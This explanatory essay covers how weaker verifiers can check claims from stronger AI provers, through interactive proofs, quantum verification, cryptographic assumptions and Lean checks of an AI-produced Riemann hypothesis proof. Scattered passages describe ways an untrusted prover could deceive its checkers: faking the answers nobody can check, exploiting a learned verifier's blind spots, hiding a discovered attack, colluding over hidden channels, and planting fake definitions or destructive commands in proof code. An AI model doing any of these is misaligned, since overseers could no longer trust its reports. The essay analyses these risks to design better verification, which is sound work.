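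Timing faults matter less in the beacon test, because a loose connector can't cause a 24-hour error. But if the device can send a signal back by only 60 nanoseconds, its testers will face all the problems that OPERA did.

### A computer with a loop in it

The testers might prefer a check that needs no beacon. If the device can send information back in time, a computer could use it to solve problems that would otherwise take far too long, and the solution could serve as evidence that anyone can check.

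Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, give two reasons against letting a computer run for as long as it needs and then sending the answer back to the start. Someone who received the answer could change the question, a version of the grandfather paradox. And a computation that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years still has to run for that long, whenever its answer arrives. For a fair comparison, the computation inside the loop has to be short.

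They use a rule that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991. Whatever comes out of the loop at the beginning must be the same as what goes in at the end. If the machine in the loop turns x into M(x), the rule requires M(x) = x. A machine that flips a single bit, the simplest form of the grandfather paradox, seems to make this impossible, since 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0.

Deutsch applies the rule to probabilities. If the bit is 1 with probability p, then after the flip it is 1 with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is ½. The traveller is born with probability ½, so kills the grandfather with probability ½, so is born with probability ½. In quantum mechanics the condition is ρ = Φ(ρ), where ρ is the quantum version of a probability distribution and Φ is the effect of one pass through the machine. Deutsch proved that at least one such ρ always exists.

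A three-bit search shows how this could solve a problem. There are eight candidates, 0 to 7, and only 5 is right. The machine checks the candidate that comes out of the loop. If it is right, the machine sends it back unchanged. Otherwise the machine adds 1, or changes 7 to 0, and sends back the result.

If 3 came out, the machine would send back 4, which breaks the rule. Spreading the probability over several candidates does not help. Only 5 could lead to 6, but 5 always leads to itself, so 6 must have probability zero. Only 6 leads to 7, so 7 has probability zero as well, and the same reasoning eliminates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. All the probability has to be on 5, so the machine finds it with a single check. With 300 bits there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ candidates, and the machine would still check only one.

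Aaronson and Watrous proved that a computer with such a loop could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether White can force a win in Go on an n × n board within n² moves. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

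In their construction, the loop holds one step of a long computation and a bit for the final answer. Each pass advances the computation by one step. When the computation ends, the machine sets the bit to "yes" or "no", according to the result, and starts again. If the bit were wrong, the machine would correct it at the end, and the wrong value could never recur. The only consistent state is therefore an equal mixture of all the steps, each paired with the right answer. Using a quantum computer adds no power, because an ordinary computer with modest memory can also work out the consistent state, given enough time.

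### Who chose the question?

Bennett, Leung and colleagues (2009), in *Can closed timelike curves or nonlinear quantum mechanics improve quantum state discrimination*, object that this works only for a question fixed in advance, independently of everything else in the universe. In a real test, someone has to choose the question, perhaps by tossing a coin, and remember it to check the answer. Deutsch's rule then applies to the average over all the questions that could have been chosen, so the loop's output has no correlation with the question that was actually chosen.

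Suppose a coin decides whether the right answer in the three-bit search is 5 or 2. Averaged over the coin, the machine sends 5 back unchanged half the time and moves on to 6 the other half. It treats 2 the same way. The consistent mixture gives 5 and 2 a probability of 20% each and the other six candidates 10% each, whichever way the coin fell. The loop produces the right answer 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a blind guess. With many more candidates, the advantage becomes negligible.

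Bennett and colleagues accept the PSPACE theorem under its own definition of computing, but they call that definition problematic. They suggest that a loop of this kind might output who wins at Go on the standard 19 × 19 board but be no help with a board of any other size. They argue that nobody had shown loops to be useful when the question can vary, but they did not prove that loops are useless.

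Their argument is a problem for the beacon test. A random pulse is also set by the universe, so under Deutsch's rule the printout would have no correlation with it, and a real time machine of this kind would match the beacon no more often than by chance. Deutsch himself interprets the loop as connecting different universes. On that view, the device would be printing another universe's pulse.

*Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) proposes a different rule, which preserves the correlations. Any measurement must give the same results on what enters the loop as it would on what comes out. Histories that contradict themselves then have probability zero, and the probabilities of the remaining histories scale up so that they add up to one. A traveller who tries to shoot their grandfather always fails, because even a tiny chance of a misfire becomes a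 certainty. A device that worked this way could pass the beacon test.

Lloyd and colleagues also simulated the grandfather paradox with single photons. Each photon's polarisation represented a traveller going forward in time, and its path represented one going back. A rotating plate acted as the gun and could flip the polarisation. They kept only the runs in which a final measurement gave the result that a closed loop would require. In those runs, the measured probability that the photon "killed" its earlier self was 0.01 ± 0.04, which is consistent with zero.

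The experiment imitated a loop by discarding runs, a method called *post-selection*, so nothing travelled back in time. This method needs far more runs as the problem grows. To solve the three-bit search this way, you would guess at random and discard every wrong guess, keeping about one run in eight. For 300 bits, you would keep about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰. A real loop would be fast only because the laws of physics would prevent the wrong guesses. Lloyd and colleagues calculate that such a loop could solve the problems in a class called PP. Researchers think PP is smaller than PSPACE, but it includes every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

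### Solving hard problems would not prove time travel

Suppose the device solves problems that the testers choose and that nobody else can solve. The testers could check a solution to a search problem directly. Even for PSPACE problems, where most answers have no short witness, a weak verifier can catch a false answer by questioning the device. The testers would then know that the device is extremely powerful.

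They would not know why. No one has proved that PSPACE problems are hard for ordinary computers, so the device might contain an ordinary chip running a fast method that humans have missed. AI systems have already helped overturn standard assumptions about which problems are hard. A fast method and a time machine would both produce correct answers, so correct answers cannot show which one the device uses.

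The theory of loops does not help much either. If Bennett and colleagues are right, success on freely chosen questions would be evidence against Deutsch's kind of loop but compatible with the post-selected kind or a clever algorithm. The testers could rule out the algorithm by demanding the answer before anyone has chosen the question, but that would repeat the beacon test, with the same limit.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

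The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that many reports of discoveries by AI systems fail this standard. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a result was already there. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Few reports include the full conversation with the model, which would show how much the humans contributed, and they usually leave out failed attempts. Mossel wants the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model itself and the complete transcripts to be public.

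Most of these demands concern whether an AI system reasoned its way to something new. The beacon test does not depend on that, because everyone can see a device fail to report tomorrow's pulse correctly even if its design stays secret.

However, someone who seals a million predictions of 20 bits each can expect about one to match by luck, and could reveal only that one. This is also post-selection, but the discarded runs go unreported. To prevent it, the testers have to publish the number of runs beforehand and count every one.

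Claimants should state in advance which result would refute them, though Mossel does not ask for this. Otherwise, after a miss, a defender could say that the device works by Deutsch's rule and printed a pulse from another universe. Nobody could disprove that, so no beacon experiment could count against the device. If the AI system has already stated that the device will print *this* world's pulse, a miss refutes the claim, whatever happened in the other universe.

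## Questioning a stronger prover: chess positions and quantum computers

A superhuman chess player studies a position on a board 100 squares wide and announces that White can force a win within 10,000 moves. As far as anyone knows, this claim has no short witness. A full plan for White would need a reply to every possible sequence of Black moves, which is more than any computer could store. Playing Black yourself would tell you little, because a loss would show only that the player is better than you. You could check some lines of the plan at random, but a single Black defence could make the claim false, and you would have to find it among more lines of play than the universe has atoms.

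In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed a different way to check such claims. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier asks a strong prover random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover can always get a true claim accepted, and any prover has at most a small chance of getting a false one accepted. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) states the main theorem, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990: the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer with a time loop could solve, and it includes chess on large boards with a move limit like the one above.

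### A sum with four terms

The core of the method is the *sum-check protocol*, and a small example shows every part of it. Let g(x, y) = xy + 2x, with all arithmetic done modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The prover claims that the four values of g, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 5. (They are 0, 0, 2 and 3.) Suppose the verifier is too weak to add four terms but can compute g at one point.

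The prover first adds over y only and leaves X as an unknown: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 3X = 5X. The conversation then runs like this:

| The prover sends | The verifier checks | Random challenge | Value to defend next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5X | At 0 and 1 it gives 0 + 5 = 5, as claimed | X = 10 | 50 |
| 10Y + 20 | At 0 and 1 it gives 20 + 30 = 50 | Y = 7 | 90 |
| Nothing more | g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 = 90, so the verifier accepts | | |

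Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It can't send 5X, whose values add up to 5, so it sends 6X. The lines 5X and 6X agree only at X = 0. After the challenge X = 10, the prover has to defend 60 when the true value is 50. It might send 20Y + 20, which gives 20 + 40 = 60. At Y = 7 that line gives 160, or 63 modulo 97. The verifier computes g(10, 7) = 90 and rejects the claim.

A lying prover goes undetected only if a challenge falls where the false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once among the 97 possible challenges, so the chance is at most 1/97 in each round and at most 2/97 (about 2%) overall.

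For a sum over n variables, where no variable appears to a power higher than d, the same argument modulo a prime p shows that a liar's chance of success is at most nd/p. With 300 variables, the sum has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms. If d is 10 and p is 2¹²⁷ − 1, a liar succeeds at most about twice in 10³⁵ attempts, and the verifier reads only 300 polynomials with at most 11 coefficients each. Sampling a few thousand terms would almost never find a false one. The protocol works because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point, so a check at a random point is very likely to expose it.

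The questions have to be unpredictable. A liar who knew that the first challenge would be 10 could send 56X + 72. Modulo 97, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 10 is 50, the true value. The liar could answer honestly from then on and pass.

### From sums to chess

To apply this to chess, the verifier turns the rules into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The claim about the position is that there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is another White move, and so on for 10,000 moves. "For every" also becomes a multiplication, and "there is" becomes a combination of multiplications and subtractions.

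Each multiplication can double the highest power of a variable, so after a few hundred moves the polynomials would be too long to send. Shamir solved this problem. Alexander Shen's later, simpler version adds rounds in which the prover replaces x² with x, which doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1.

The questions soon stop being about chess. The values 0 and 1 show whether a piece is on a square, but the verifier asks about values such as 10 and 7, which have no meaning in chess. The verifier therefore needs no skill at the game, but it ends up knowing only that White wins, not how.

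### What the honest prover has to pay

The last check requires the verifier to compute g, so somebody has to write the claim as an exact formula. The rules of chess make this possible for claims about chess positions, but nobody can write "This machine will do no harm" as a formula until somebody defines harm precisely enough to calculate with. The proof then covers only harm as defined.

The other difficulty is that, to find its first polynomial, the prover has to add up the whole game tree, including values that correspond to no position, and nobody knows a fast way to do this in general. A player that recognises a winning position by judgment, as strong chess programs largely do, could be right that White can win and still be unable to prove it, so its failure to complete the protocol would not be evidence against the claim.

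Proving takes much less computation when the prover has already done a calculation of manageable size and only has to show that it did so correctly. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) reports that in two such protocols, from 2008 and 2013, proving takes longer than the calculation by only a constant or logarithmic factor. Theorists call these proofs *doubly efficient* because they are practical for both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes them for AI safety as an alternative to having two AI systems argue before a judge. *iSMC* (2026) builds interactive certification into a model checker, a program that tests whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state.

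### More than one prover

A verifier can check much harder claims if it can question two provers separately and compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that a verifier can then confirm an exponentially long computation in polynomial time, so its own work grows only modestly with the size of the problem. This would cover chess with no limit on the number of moves. The exact result, from around 1990, is MIP = NEXP, which means that several provers can establish any claim whose proof may be exponentially long. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved MIP* = RE, for provers that share entangled quantum particles. Such provers can convince a verifier that a given program will eventually stop, although no algorithm can decide that question for every program. Both theorems let the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so two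 copies of one AI system would qualify. But the guarantee fails if the copies can communicate during the questioning, even through a hidden channel.

### Models that prove their own answers

An AI system can give right answers without being able to prove them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) trained systems to do both. They call a system *self-proving* if, on most inputs, it gives a correct answer and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

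The test problem was to find the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model also has to supply two coefficients, here −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

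The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on numbers up to 10,000. A model without proof training almost always gave the right divisor but no proof. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved its answer 60.3% of the time, and further training that rewarded it for proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. A model whose examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation reached 96%. The remaining 4% is a loss of completeness, which means a user would sometimes get no usable answer. The user would still never accept a wrong answer, whatever had happened in training.

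The coefficients are a witness that fits in one message, so these experiments did not test a long interrogation. They also required people to know already how to check the answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on verifiers that people design by hand, and studies verifiers that learn the task instead. A trained verifier might handle claims that nobody can formalise, but it could have blind spots, like the shallow judge in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, and a prover could learn to exploit them.

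More recent work relaxes other idealized assumptions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who may make mistakes while questioning a language model, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier performs every check exactly. Three of the four people behind self-proving models later wrote *Interactive proofs with noisy data* (2026), which is cited in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026). In a proof of proximity, the verifier reads only a small part of the data and accepts the weaker conclusion that the data are at least close to satisfying the claim.

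### A machine whose output nobody can predict

Physicists already use quantum computers, which are provers that can outperform their verifiers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. A supercomputer can just about handle the 10¹⁵ or so numbers needed for 50 qubits, but not the 10³⁰ or so needed for 100.

In a common test, the machine runs a random program many times and returns a string of n bits each time. Quantum mechanics makes some strings likelier than others. For each string x that appears, the tester calculates the probability p(x) that a perfect machine would produce it, and then works out the *cross-entropy* score:

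F = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x)) − 1

Coin flips score about 0, because the average probability over all strings is 1/2ⁿ. A perfect machine scores about 1 on a large random program. In 2019 Google estimated that its 53-qubit processor scored roughly 0.002 on the hardest programs, which is low but clearly above zero. It inferred this from simpler programs, because it could not calculate p(x) for the hardest ones.

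In August 2025 a Chinese team reported a related experiment with 3,050 photons, and Aaronson commented that checking the results directly would still take exponential time. He wrote that testers can directly check the output of random programs on up to about 50 qubits. At 100 qubits, researchers believe that checking the output is as hard as faking it. The mathematician Gil Kalai replied on Aaronson's blog that claims about large machines therefore rest on extrapolation from smaller or simpler cases. Kalai also wrote that Google's 2019 analysis was flawed even for 12 to 20 qubits. Aaronson disagrees with Kalai about the experiments but agrees that verification is their biggest weakness.

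Extrapolating from programs the testers can simulate to programs they can't is reasonable for a machine with ordinary faults. It doesn't protect against a prover that can tell the two apart, since that prover could compute the checkable answers correctly and make up the rest.

Google next measured a single number instead of drawing random strings. Its researchers used a 103-qubit processor to study how a disturbance spreads through the qubits and partly returns. In October 2025 they announced in *Nature* a result that they estimated would take a leading supercomputer 13,000 times as long. They called the advantage verifiable because another good quantum computer should get the same number. This is replication, as when ICARUS repeated OPERA's measurement, and it requires a second machine that does not share the first one's faults. If one AI system designed both machines, their agreement would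 be much weaker evidence.

### Mahadev's protocol

In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed how someone with only an ordinary computer could check a quantum computation. Earlier work had shown that a correct computation can produce a quantum state that a verifier can test by measuring each qubit in one of two ways. In Mahadev's protocol the verifier has no quantum equipment, so the prover has to make the measurements and could lie about them. The protocol uses cryptography to prevent this.

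For a qubit, the verifier sends the prover a scrambling function and keeps a secret key that undoes it. The function either gives the same output for two different inputs or gives every input a different output. Without the key, the prover can't tell which type it is, so it doesn't know which measurement the verifier wants. The prover applies the function to its quantum state and reports the output, which commits it to that state. The verifier then randomly asks for either an input that produces the reported output or a measurement result. The input is easy to check and exposes a prover that never made a proper commitment, while the measurement result is decoded with the key.

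The scrambling relies on a problem called *learning with errors*. Suppose someone has secret numbers a and b and reveals that 2a + 4b is approximately 10 modulo 17. If a is 3 and b is 5, the exact value is 9, so the error is 1. Anyone could solve for the secrets if the equations were exact, but nobody has found a fast method, even for a quantum computer, when there are small random errors and hundreds of unknowns.

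Researchers have run small versions of related protocols on trapped-ion quantum computers, with secrets short enough for an ordinary computer to find. The full protocol needs a large, error-corrected quantum computer.

Shamir's theorem also applies to quantum computations, since PSPACE includes everything a quantum computer can do efficiently. But the honest prover in his protocol may need far more power than a quantum computer has. Nobody knows whether a quantum computer could convince an ordinary verifier that its answers are correct without a second prover or an unproved assumption.

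### When the prover can break the assumption

The 2/97 limit in the sum-check example follows from the geometry of straight lines, so a more intelligent prover can't exceed it. Mahadev's guarantee holds only against provers that can't solve learning with errors quickly, which is why theorists call her protocol an *argument* rather than a proof. Learning with errors is thought to be hard mainly because capable people have failed to solve it quickly, which is weak evidence that a prover more capable than all of them would fail too.

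Many practical systems have a similar weakness because they remove the conversation. Instead of waiting for random challenges, the prover computes them by hashing its own messages, so it can publish the whole proof at once. The proof can be trusted only if the hash behaves like real randomness. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed, without superhuman help, that a cheat can get a computation with a false result past one widely studied protocol, whatever hash its designers choose.

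Then in 2026 AI systems began to break assumptions that people had trusted. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in its mathematics would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether anyone could find it. Claude found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 and with little human guidance. The expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

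People could check this attack easily. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key of the smallest version takes 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Claude's other result was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen encryptions, so nobody can run it. Claude developed it in a week, and two researchers who were not cryptographers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

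The AES work also shows how a problem's reputation for being hard can discourage close study of it. In early runs, Claude gave up and wrote that AES was hard, and a researcher had to urge it several times to look for new ideas. Human experts may have neglected other problems for the same reason.

In October 2026, two standard assumptions about everyday computing were disproved. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and researchers had assumed that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps. They had also assumed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 by simplifying and strengthening a proof from an internal Anthropic model. For a list of a million numbers,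 the lower 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead.

### The exponential time hypothesis

Three weeks later a more famous assumption fell, the *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Imagine n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis states that even the best method needs at least 2 to the power εn steps, for some fixed number ε above zero. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems were hard.

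OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own proof the next day. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both methods as

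2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n),

where O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually falls below any fixed ε, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.16 for 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

There is therefore no practical gain. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no algorithm of Anthropic's general type can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

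In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a China Science Daily report, 许 (2026) says that OpenAI asked the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the outside check of its proof, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, even though software had verified the result. The group rewrote it before release and planned a version that people could read in full.

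Brunner and colleagues recommend falling back on an older, weaker assumption from 1990, that the exponent cannot drop from n to a smaller fixed power, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it, and most of the old conclusions still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. Brunner and colleagues also discuss which assumptions could replace this one if it fails too.

### How much margin does a verifier need?

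None of these results breaks learning with errors, but one came close. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, published on 30 November 2026, a group of cryptographers assessed a quantum algorithm that Claude had found for certain *structured* versions of the problem. In these versions, the equations follow a pattern that keeps keys short. The computation needed for an attack on them grows much more slowly than experts had believed. At the sizes in use, the new algorithm still needs far more computation than older attacks. Anthropic reported no better attack on the unstructured version, which Mahadev used, and some of its findings strengthen the theory behind that version. A designer who had switched to structured equations for efficiency would now have reason to switch back.

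Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government and are withholding the methods, so most readers can't check the claim. If either attack is practical enough to run, the companies could prove that it works without revealing how. A stranger would create a new key, keep the secret part, and wait for the companies to recover it.

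*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such discoveries make cryptography stronger, because confidence should come from surviving scrutiny. Goldwasser is one of the inventors of interactive proofs and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument is convincing when the scrutiny comes from someone at least as capable as the likely attacker, but less so when the prover is the only system strong enough to look for an attack, because it could find one and not report it.

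A verifier who has to rely on an assumption can still make cheating harder. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and a verifier could also require a prover to pass several unrelated protocols, where they exist, so that a liar would have to break them all. The verifier can also set a deadline, because a prover has to cheat before the conversation ends, whereas someone who records an encrypted message can spend years breaking it. If the verifier uses a new key each time and allows ten minutes, an attack that takes 3 hours and 42 minutes is useless. But the verifier still has to guess how short the deadline must be, because that depends on the prover's abilities.

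### Answers that leave no choice

Even a correct answer could do harm if an untrusted AI system could choose among many correct answers. A proof might include a message meant to persuade its reader, and a working program might do something beyond its task. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, considered this problem in two posts on the forum LessWrong in December 2010. One suggested running the AI system entirely in encrypted form, so that its output would be meaningless until people chose to decrypt it. The security of this method would depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and the known ways to build such a system use the lattice problems that Claude has been studying.

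His other idea was to accept only answers that the question determines uniquely, such as the prime factors of RSA-896 in increasing order. A source can pass the check only by giving those two numbers, so it cannot use them to influence the reader, whatever its motives.

Sum-check has the same property at every step. The only correct first message in the example was 5X, and after the challenge 10, the only correct reply was 10Y + 20. A prover that sends anything else will almost certainly fail. The prover can still choose whether and when to fail, which gives it a little influence. A verifier can reduce that influence by ignoring everything about a failed attempt except that it failed.

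## The Riemann hypothesis proof: 17 million lines that no one has read

The sum-check protocol works only while the prover stays to answer questions. With a formal proof, the prover hands over a file that anyone with a suitable computer can check without asking the prover anything. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in this form on 20 November 2026, and no person had read it from beginning to end.

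The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and near a large number x, about one number in ln x (the natural logarithm of x) is prime. Adding up these rates predicts about 78,627 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of x, and at a million it cannot exceed about 550.

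Riemann put this in terms of the *zeta function*, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which he extended to complex numbers s. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, states the hypothesis in its usual form, that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line where the real part of s is ½. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. Zeros on the line give waves that grow like √x, and a zero off the line would give one that grows faster. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros and found none off the line, but there are infinitely many zeros in total.

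Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He posted a four-page note and an archive of code for Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, roughly seven times as many lines as Lean's mathematical library. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the files contains comments. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

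There was no paper for the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that a written version would be unreadable and more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that number a joke, and that the real figure is about 60,000.

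### How a small program checks a long proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined proof so strictly that checking one became mechanical. As Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, such a proof is a list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier lines, A and "A implies B". To check a line, a program compares it with the axioms and the earlier lines. The check doesn't depend on where the argument is going, so a longer proof takes more time to check but no more skill. A human referee who misjudged one line in 10,000 would make about 1,700 mistakes in 17 million lines, while a correct program would make none.

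Lean uses a richer logic, in which a statement and its proof are separate objects. The proof is an expression called a *term*. For example, suppose a theorem h in the library takes any number n and a proof that n is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that n is even. If k is a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, then the term "h 12 k" is a proof that 12 is even.

The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out what a term proves and compares the result with the statement. If somebody writes "h 14 k" to prove that 14 is even, the kernel rejects the term because k is a proof about 12, not 14, even though the statement is true.

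People and AI systems usually write commands that make other parts of Lean build the terms. Those parts are large and complicated, but a bug in them should not make Lean accept a false proof, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

The kernel takes the axioms on trust. Lean has three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- From any collection that is not empty, one can choose an element.
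- When related things are grouped together, they become equal, as ½ and 2/4 are the same fraction.

An author can add axioms, including false ones, or fill a gap in the proof with a placeholder called "sorry". But Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, and either would appear on that list.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He explained what a reader should ask before believing AI-generated Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises his four questions. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves really the stated one? Could the proof be exploiting a kernel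 bug?

Buzzard gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel cannot detect that the author meant something else. This problem affects some of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had settled the statement in advance. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. In words, the definition is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the library assigns one by convention and the definition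 leaves that point out.)

The definition depends on the library's definition of the zeta function, which could also be wrong. The project that developed this part of the library, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), also proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would have been hard with badly mistaken definitions. An AI system would probably write its own statement of a theorem about time machines, and people would need much longer to check that statement.

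Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. He recommends running such code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling it can execute commands that delete files.

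Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled Alpöge's code on the day of the announcement. His log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), shows that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.

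Code that compiles can still prove the wrong theorem. Code that imports Mathlib could define its own "Riemann hypothesis" that is easy to prove, and nobody was going to find one wrong definition by reading 17 million lines. So members of the community wrote a separate *challenge file* that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of a checker called con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in the challenge file. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official copies byte for byte.

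To test for a bug in the kernel, checkers ran several different kernels on an *export* of the proof. This is a file of 61.6 gigabytes that contains the finished terms and none of the code that built them. The export cannot execute commands, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with these checks. Sutherland's log gives the following results for 20 November:

| Checker | Result | Time |
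|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, an independent kernel | Accepted the full export | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, a kernel modelled on Lean's own | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |

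Five of the modules first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, and passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche did not check the proof because it did not support one type of definition used there. These limitations could stop a checker from accepting a valid proof, but not make it accept an invalid one. Lean's own kernel was still checking the full export when Sutherland last updated the log, but the communities' statement lists the kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof.

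Claude helped check the proof as well as produce it. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein describes his separate set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude also wrote con-leche. This would be a serious weakness if Sutherland's and Rubinstein's logs were the only evidence, but Sutherland published the export and instructions for checking it, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check in a few minutes. Official Lean and nanoda, which human programmers wrote, also accepted the proof.

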